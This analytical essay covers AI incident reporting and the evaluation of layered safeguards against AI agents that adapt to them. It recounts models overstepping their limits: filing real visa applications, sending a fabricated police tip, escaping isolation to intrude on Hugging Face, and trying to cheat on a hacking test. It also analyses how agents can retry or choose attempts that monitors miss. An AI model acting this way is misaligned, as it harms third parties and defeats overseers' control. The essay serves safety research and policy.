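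Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which a model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The incident had little to do with failed safeguards, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual protections against hacking. Unlike most incident reports, this one includes the number of runs, so it gives the failure rate without those protections, which is one half of a control ablation. Repeating the runs in a simulation with the protections on would provide the other half.

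### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described less serious cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Two of them show how hard it is to determine why the impact was minimal.

In the first incident, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), none had been processed when the episode was discovered.

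There are at least three possible explanations:

- The department checks for incomplete applications and would have rejected these. An outsider's safeguard would then deserve the credit.
- Staff had not yet reached them. The delay would then have been luck, and Anthropic's report to the government may have prevented the department from wasting time on them.
- The model happened to leave out information without which nobody could process an application. That would also have been luck, since a more thorough model might have invented the missing details.

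"None were processed" is consistent with all three, but the department could probably settle this by checking what normally happens to incomplete applications and how long it takes.

In the second case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny reports that the model sent an invented tip on 18 July. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

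Here the safeguard that acted belonged to the police, though it is less certain that it was necessary. The model had left the name and contact fields empty and had not described anyone, so a detective who read the tip might have ignored it. Anthropic's safeguards did not limit the harm. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

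*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that detection of a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The 72 days support this, although OpenAI's 15 minutes in September suggest that developers can do much better when they monitor the right activity.

Anthropic has since built tools that, in tests, blocked all of the cases in its October report. This is weaker evidence than blocking new cases would be, because Anthropic already knew about these. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

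### What the rules ask for

Reporting rules differ in how serious an event has to be and in what the developer has to explain.

| Rules | Status | Deadline | Near misses | Information about safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Mostly excluded | Only a short description of the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Mostly excluded | No standard for reports yet |
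| EU AI Act and code of practice | Binding law with a voluntary code | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Included as background to a serious incident | Failed or circumvented safeguards |
| Practices from three US agencies | Voluntary, October 2026 | None | Included | Evidence and root causes |

California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so some near misses could qualify. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. If a break-in at another company is below the threshold, the state will learn about very few attempts that safeguards stopped.

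New York's shorter reporting deadline won't help much in identifying which safeguard worked. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. Without them, one developer might list every safeguard while another writes only that the system contained the event. Matias and Zhang also think the act gives some companies an incentive not to report.

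Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, a report on a serious incident should include the chain of events, a root-cause analysis that covers failed safeguards, and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. This would explain why an attempt got past some safeguards, but a list of failed safeguards doesn't identify the one that finally stopped it. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI objects that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

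The US *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, has the widest scope. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI.) It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can count as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

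The line between a near miss and an incident is hard to apply when there are several layers of safeguards. Suppose an agent gets past a company's network block, and a monitor then stops it before it reaches anyone else. Safety engineers in other industries would call that a near miss, but under the American definition it is arguably an incident, because the agent compromised one of the controls. If the network block had held, it would be a near miss at most. The distinction therefore depends on whether any safeguard failed, so a company has to know which ones did before it can classify an event.

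Hoefer says the practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, and a report afterwards. A developer that followed them would have much of the evidence needed to tell which safeguard worked, but they are voluntary. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House moved towards compulsory reporting after Anthropic's October disclosure. According to Hoefer, a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and has put an official in charge of designing the process.

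GovAI makes seven proposals:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell which agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
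7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons.

The first and fifth would do the most to show which safeguards work. Without reports of near misses, regulators see only each safeguard's failures. Without preserved data, nobody can check a company's account of what would have happened. The Decoder describes a related proposal from METR that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. The proposal focuses on what motivated the model, so even an excellent investigation of that kind might not establish which safeguard stopped it.

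### The fields a report would need

To let a reader assign credit, an incident report needs five pieces of information:

- **State:** whether each safeguard was on, off or changed.
- **Verdict:** whether it would have stopped the attempt, including safeguards that came after the first catch.
- **Time:** when it gave that verdict and when anyone acted on it.
- **What would have happened otherwise:** the likely result if the safeguard had not acted, or if an absent one had been on, with the evidence for this.
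- **Discovery:** who found the event, how and when.

The first four have to be filled in separately for each safeguard. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's account supports these entries:

| Safeguard | State | Verdict and time | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | On, repaired on 5–6 July | Stopped three attempts on 6 July, missed others from 8 July | Agents might have got out up to two days earlier |
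| Classifiers that block hacking | Off for the test | None | They would have blocked the test itself |
| Monitor of written reasoning | Not running on this test | None | A page more than a day before the intrusion, with an unknown response |
| Security monitoring tool | On | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Agents might have stayed in OpenAI's systems for longer |
| On-call responders | On duty | Let the test continue on 27 June, took a service offline on 5 July, stopped the test by 20 July | Stopping on 27 June might have prevented the intrusion or only delayed it |
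| Hugging Face's access controls | On | Refused some requests during the intrusion, missed others | Unknown |
| Hugging Face's incident response | Active by 16 July | Had replaced two credentials by 20 July | The intrusion might have continued |

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after the alert of 19 July.

The columns for state, verdict and time are mostly factual, but the last column is mostly guesswork. Some of the guesses could be checked. If Hugging Face's logs contain attempts by agents to use the old credentials after it replaced them, its response stopped at least those attempts. If the logs contain none, the agents had probably stopped for another reason. Investigators could test OpenAI's safeguards by running control ablations in a simulation, but this is harder for outsiders because OpenAI has put the model responsible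 for most of the activity into restricted storage.

### Cost, liability and security

Investigating incidents takes a lot of work. Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts, and even a brief investigation of one incident took three people six days on site. A developer with thousands of blocked actions a day can't investigate each one like that.

Developers can find out which safeguard worked without studying every case in detail. In Anthropic's search, a first scan reduced the transcripts that needed a closer look to 9.2 million, about 2% of the total. Automatic logs can record the state, verdict and time of each safeguard. Only working out what would have happened without a given safeguard takes a lot of work, and developers could limit that to serious incidents and a random sample of near misses. The random sample matters because a company that studies only its failures will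 learn little about the safeguards that usually work. Matias and Zhang also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less work.

Liability is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The list of fields makes this worse, because stating that a safeguard was off and would have stopped the attempt is close to admitting that the company caused the harm.

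GovAI's safe harbours are meant to address this, and aviation's confidential reporting system shows that a limited version can work. But the protection has to be narrow. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal practices already leave victims dangerously exposed, and a broad safe harbour could also leave them without compensation. A reasonable compromise would bar courts from using the report itself as evidence but let victims sue using other evidence.

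Liability can also distort reports without making them less detailed. A company has an interest in showing that the safeguards it sells would have stopped the attempt, and that the attempt succeeded only because of the unusual conditions of a test. OpenAI's findings about its absent safeguards may well be correct, but they are also the ones that most help its reputation. Independent investigators should therefore fill in the last column after a serious incident.

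Companies also worry that detailed reports will help attackers. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case for the same reason. This is a good reason not to publish how an agent got past a safeguard, but that information is rarely needed to identify which safeguard worked. The table for Hugging Face shows that the monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the intrusion and that the responders let the test continue, without describing any technical methods. If a finding would itself reveal too much, such as that a particular monitor misses a whole class of attempts, the developer could give the full record to a regulator and leave that finding out of the public report.

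## Safeguards against an AI system that adapts to them

In the invented example, the agent makes the same 1,000 attempts whatever the safeguards do. An AI control protocol can't assume this, because it has to work even if the agent is uncooperative and chooses attempts that are likely to get through. Applying the earlier measurements to such an agent runs into a simple objection:

1. A safeguard's miss rate describes a particular mix of attempts.
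2. An AI system that adapts to its safeguards changes the mix.
3. So credit measured on the old mix may be wrong for the new one.

An agent can adapt to safeguards without intending harm. After an error message, it may try another way to finish its task. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever behavior works, including actions that happen to get past a safeguard.

### When the mix changes

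The table below uses the same verdicts as before but changes which attempts the agent makes. In the second row, the agent has learned which attempts the rule misses and makes only those. In the third row, it has learned which attempts both reviewers miss.

| Attempts the agent makes | Leaks per 1,000 | Marginal contribution of the rule | Marginal contribution of each reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
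| Original mix | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Only those the rule misses | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Only those both reviewers miss | 200 | 800 | 0 |

The rule contributes nothing on the second mix, and on the third it is the only safeguard that stops anything.

These figures still assume that the agent would make the same attempts if the developer removed a safeguard. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* is one of several works that reject this assumption: when an adversary can observe the defender, *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) makes the probability of an event depend on the defender's own actions. Let π(*a* | *d*) be the probability that the agent chooses attempt *a* when it faces defence *d*, and let *m*(*a*, *d*) be the probability that this attempt leaks. The leak rate is

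Σ π(*a* | *d*) × *m*(*a*, *d*),

where the sum runs over all possible attempts. An ordinary control ablation changes *d* in the second term but not in the first. Suppose the agent makes the original mix of attempts when the rule is off, and switches to attempts that the rule misses when it is on. There are then 50 leaks per 1,000 attempts either way, so the rule's marginal contribution is 0, although an ablation with fixed attempts would put it at 40.

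Despite doubts among some security specialists, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks, because the defender doesn't know when the next successful one will come. They recommend measuring safeguards separately for each type of attack, since the attackers control the mix of attacks.

If *P*ᵢ is the share of attempts of type *i*, and two safeguards miss that type independently at rates *q*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ, their joint miss rate is

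Σ *P*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ.

In the version of the example with hard and easy attempts, a fifth of the attempts are hard and each reviewer misses half of those, so the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. If the agent makes only hard attempts, the joint miss rate rises to 25%. No mix of the two types can raise it further, so a developer who reports the rate for the worst type as well as the average has accounted for any change in the mix. The rate could still exceed 25% if the agent finds harder attempts within a type, or a type that nobody tested.

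### Repeated tries

An agent can also adapt by trying again. The rule lowers the leak rate from 5% to 1% per try, so the chance of at least one leak in *n* independent tries falls from 1 − 0.95*ⁿ* to 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*.

| Tries | At least one leak, all three safeguards | At least one leak, without the rule | Difference in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 31 |
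| 40 | 33% | 87% | 54 |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 36 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | less than 0.01 |

If one leak is enough for a disaster and the agent can keep trying, the rule only delays the disaster, on average from the 20th try to the 100th. If each leak does separate harm, the rule remains just as useful, because it still prevents 40 of every 50 leaks. Both calculations assume that no try repeats an earlier one.

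A safeguard's value therefore depends on what happens after it catches an attempt. Suppose a rule checks each attempt first, followed by reviewers A and B. A reviewer that catches an attempt shuts the agent down, but the rule only returns an error message. Of 1,000 attempts, the rule blocks 800, the reviewers stop 190 and 10 leak. The agent loses nothing when the rule blocks it, so it keeps trying until an attempt leaks or a reviewer stops one. The chance that a leak comes first is 10 / (10 + 190), or 5%. It would also be 5% without the rule, so the rule does not reduce the chance of a leak.

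If the rule's catches also shut the agent down, the agent gets only one try and the chance of a leak falls to 1%. Alternatively, the developer could send blocked commands to the reviewers, as in parallel recording, and act on their verdicts. The reviewers would catch 760 of the 800 commands that the rule blocks, so the chance of a leak before shutdown would be 10 / (10 + 950), again about 1%. Those 760 catches stop the agent from trying again, though they looked redundant when the set of attempts was fixed.

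Shutting an agent down after every catch would often interrupt harmless work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would face about four mistaken shutdowns a day. Waiting for an investigation would reduce these interruptions but give the agent time for more tries. During the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for an investigation, an agent that kept trying once a minute would have a 26% chance of at least one leak with the rule in place, or 79% without it.

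### Three meanings of failing together

When attackers adapt, "these safeguards fail together" can mean three different things. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, define a quantity for each:

- **Shared vulnerability by type of harm:** an attacker adapts to each safeguard separately, and testers check whether the same types of harmful output get past both.
- **Joint failure on the same input:** this is the joint miss rate, for which both safeguards judge the same input.
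- **Failure of the assembled defence:** the attacker adapts to the whole defence, and testers count how often it succeeds.

A shared vulnerability to a type of harm doesn't predict whether two safeguards will fail on the same input, and neither predicts whether the assembled defence will fail. Suppose one request for stolen passwords gets past reviewer A but not reviewer B, and a differently worded one gets past B but not A. The reviewers share a vulnerability to this type of harm, but neither request gets past both. A third wording still might. A low joint miss rate on old inputs can't rule this out, because an attacker facing both reviewers will look for inputs that both miss. Failures of the assembled defence are even harder to predict when a safeguard changes a request before passing it on.

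The study's main result is that no pair of its seven safeguards shared vulnerabilities detectably more than two separate runs of the same attack did against a model with no safeguards. The safeguards were not independent, because some types of harmful output were easier to obtain whichever safeguard was in place. A positive correlation between two safeguards may therefore come from the attacks and the underlying model, even if the safeguards share no flaw.

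Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that six safeguards together let through 57% of types of harm, although only 47% had got past every one of them when each was tested separately. They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance probably explains part of it. A single run against the unprotected model succeeded on 74% of types. Given how much the runs varied, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. Counting only the types that succeeded in both runs would therefore lower the measured success rate by about seven points, even with no safeguards in place.

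The evidence that the safeguards interact is stronger for harmless requests, which no attacker had chosen. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused at least once. The combined defence refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

### Control ablations

Switching off one safeguard and comparing the results is still the right design, but using a fixed set of attempts can badly misestimate the safeguard's effect. One of the seven safeguards was a guard model, an AI model that classifies requests and responses. It cut one attacking program's success rate from 74% to 3%, and a second program's from 22% to 19%. The guard's marginal contribution was therefore 71 percentage points against the first program but only 3 against the second, although the second had only a thirtieth of the first one's search budget.

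This can be fixed by letting the attacker adapt separately to each version of the defence, with the same number of tries for each. In the main tests, the attacker began with attacks that had already succeeded against the unprotected model, then searched further against each safeguard. This extra search could make a safeguard look less useful than it was.

Adapting attempts separately to each version of a defence means that testers no longer compare the same attempts. On a second, more cautious model, attacks succeeded 50% of the time with one safeguard on and 15% with no safeguards, which made the safeguard look harmful. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed reran the attempts developed against that safeguard, 53% succeeded with it and 42% without it, a difference that could be chance. Most of the apparent harm came from the attempts being stronger. Testers should therefore run each set of attempts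 against both versions of the defence. They should also repeat the whole search several times, because on the second model a third run overturned a clear result about shared vulnerability from two earlier runs.

Testers can also measure how much work it takes to get past a safeguard. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring the average time to the first successful intrusion. The invented example counts tries instead of time, and the average is 100 with the rule and 20 without it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* uses a similar measure and says that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This measure covers only the first success, and an attacker who has found a weakness may need almost no work to use it again.

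### Near-miss records

Near-miss records are still good evidence that a certain kind of attempt happens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a model that persistently tried to cheat on a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model's attempt to reach the institute's evaluation systems from outside set off a security alert but caused no damage. That event is worth knowing about even if no fault tree assigns it a probability. AISI treats its count of detected cheating as a lower limit.

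Trends in these records are much harder to interpret when the agent adapts to its safeguards. A drop in near misses can mean that a safeguard got worse, but it could also mean that a safeguard deters the agent from trying, in which case a safeguard with no catches might be preventing the most failures.

A high block rate in a safeguard's log can also overstate how much the safeguard helped. On the second model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one safeguard blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%) but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

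As with any blocked command, a developer should continue near misses in a simulation. The developer should also repeat planted tests and audits whenever the model changes, because a monitor that caught most of the last model's attempts may miss more of the next model's. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

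### Fault trees

When failures may be deliberate, the structure of a fault tree remains more reliable than its probabilities, because a combination of failures that causes a leak does so whether they are accidental or deliberate. Nuclear security analysts therefore adapt safety models by replacing equipment failures with malicious acts, and then replacing those acts with the places where someone could carry them out. They look for the smallest set of places whose protection would block every route to a release of radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's most recent guidance on this task is *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024).

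In the invented example, a perfect rule would block every route to a leak, but nobody can guarantee that a rule will never miss a command. The method is more practical for things a developer can lock, such as the setting that turns off all three safeguards.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) explain how experts' estimates of attack probabilities can be wrong when the attacker knows them. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker, knowing the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard. The attacker chooses the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen.

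Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an attacker can target one of two ports, with a 60% chance of success at the first and 30% at the second, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which would save 900,000 of those people if the attack came there, or protect both lightly, which would save 800,000 at either port. A defender using an ordinary analysis would expect an attack on the first port, where heavy protection saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting both ports lightly.

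But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack on the first port would work, and switch to the second if it wouldn't. Protecting both ports then saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting only the first still saves 540,000. The defender's initial probabilities were correct, and the analysis failed because it left out what the attacker could learn.

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster. A defender of that view can say that analysts should take the attacker's knowledge into account, but Brown and Cox respond that doing so may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not.

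They recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the probabilities that could be right and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Suppose the developer in the invented example has to give up one safeguard and considers only the three mixes in the earlier table. The worst mix leaks every time without the rule, but only 200 times per 1,000 without one reviewer, so the developer should keep the rule. If the list includes every possible mix, the method can't separate the options, because an agent that knew every verdict could repeat one of the 10 attempts that already leak, and all the defences would fail every time. The developer still has to judge what the agent could find out.

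*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative that doesn't assume the worst. The analyst puts probabilities on what the opponent wants and knows, and separately on how the opponent makes decisions, then works out what the opponent is likely to do. Uncertainty about how an attack will turn out is kept separate from both. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the approach to threats from inside an organisation, and an AI agent with access to company systems would also be an insider.

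For example, a developer might think it 80% likely that the agent doesn't adapt, 15% likely that it has learned what the rule misses, and 5% likely that it has learned what both reviewers miss. If removing a safeguard wouldn't change the agent's choices, the rule's expected marginal contribution is

0.80 × 40 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 800 = 72 leaks per 1,000 attempts,

compared with about 16 for each reviewer. More than half of the rule's value comes from a possibility that the developer considers only 5% likely. The answer is therefore very sensitive to a guess, and Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the opponent's choice is usually the hardest probability to obtain.

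### Swiss-cheese models

An adapting agent can look for a path through the holes in the Swiss-cheese model, or learn one from another agent, rather than relying on the holes to line up by chance. The model is still useful for finding latent conditions, but the number of safeguards is a poor guide to how hard such a path is to find.

Littlewood and Strigini show this with the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find one another and can cover for each other. Destroying all the buildings that house them takes nearly 13 times as much work as destroying one. But if every server has the same software flaw, attacking all 13 takes little more work than attacking one. And if corrupting a single server could corrupt the rest, each additional server would be another way in. An AI reviewer with permission to change the other safeguards' settings would similarly be another way in.

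A better diagram would therefore mark what the slices share and which ones can change the others. Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish three ways to make layers different. Designers can keep the layers apart, build them by different methods, or use "tailored diversity", which makes each layer strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Tailored diversity is the best suited to defending against an adapting agent, but designers have to know what each layer misses and update the layers as the agent changes.

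### Whether correlation matters against an intelligent adversary

An intelligent adversary can make safeguards fail together even if they would normally fail separately. This is an argument against measuring the correlation between failures, and a serious objection to applying Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques to highly capable AI. Some people conclude that one very strong safeguard is better than many weak ones, since a capable enough attacker could get past any number of weak ones with little extra work.

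Researchers who measure correlation accept much of this. Yang, whose tests involved no adversary, warns that even safeguards worth about two independent layers may not withstand an attack aimed at what both miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the analogy with separately written programs does not hold here, because models of those programs assume a fixed distribution of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini think the models also apply to security. The two positions are compatible, because the formula for joint misses holds for any mix of inputs, but the number it gives for one mix may be wrong for another.

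Measuring correlation is still useful. If two safeguards often miss the same ordinary attempts, an adversary can do at least as well by making those attempts. A high joint miss rate is therefore enough to reject a pair of safeguards, although a low one is not enough to approve it. An adversary also has to find the shared weakness, which may take many tries, and each try could be caught. Many harmful attempts are ordinary mistakes, and the usual measurements remain valid for those.

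Relying on one strong safeguard is also difficult in practice because developers have to know which safeguard is strong. Anyone who had tested the seven safeguards with only the first attacking program would have kept the guard model and perhaps dropped the rest, even though the guard model's performance depended more on the choice of attacker than any other safeguard's did. Many weak layers are a poor substitute for a strong one, as the critics say, but developers can't yet identify a strong one reliably enough to do without the others.

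### Safety cases

A safety case for a system that might adapt has to cover the attacker in its argument. Littlewood and Strigini think probabilities in safety cases are often valuable mainly because they lay out an expert's reasoning for others to criticise. Here, that reasoning should include which attackers the testers used, the highest leak rate any of those attackers achieved, how many tries an agent could make before someone stopped it, and the evidence that stopping it would work.

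Suppose the developer will accept a 5% chance of at least one leak. At a leak rate of 1%, the agent can have five tries, since 1 − 0.99⁵ is 4.9%. Without the rule, it can have only one. The rule therefore allows four extra tries, which might let people manage a response that would otherwise have to be automatic.

The estimate is too optimistic if the agent is better at finding weaknesses than the testers' attacker was. On the more cautious model, the first attacking program never got past all seven safeguards in 300 attempts. By the earlier formula, that program's true success rate is probably below about 1%, but this limit doesn't apply to any other attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore report finding no successful attack within their search budget, rather than a success rate of zero.
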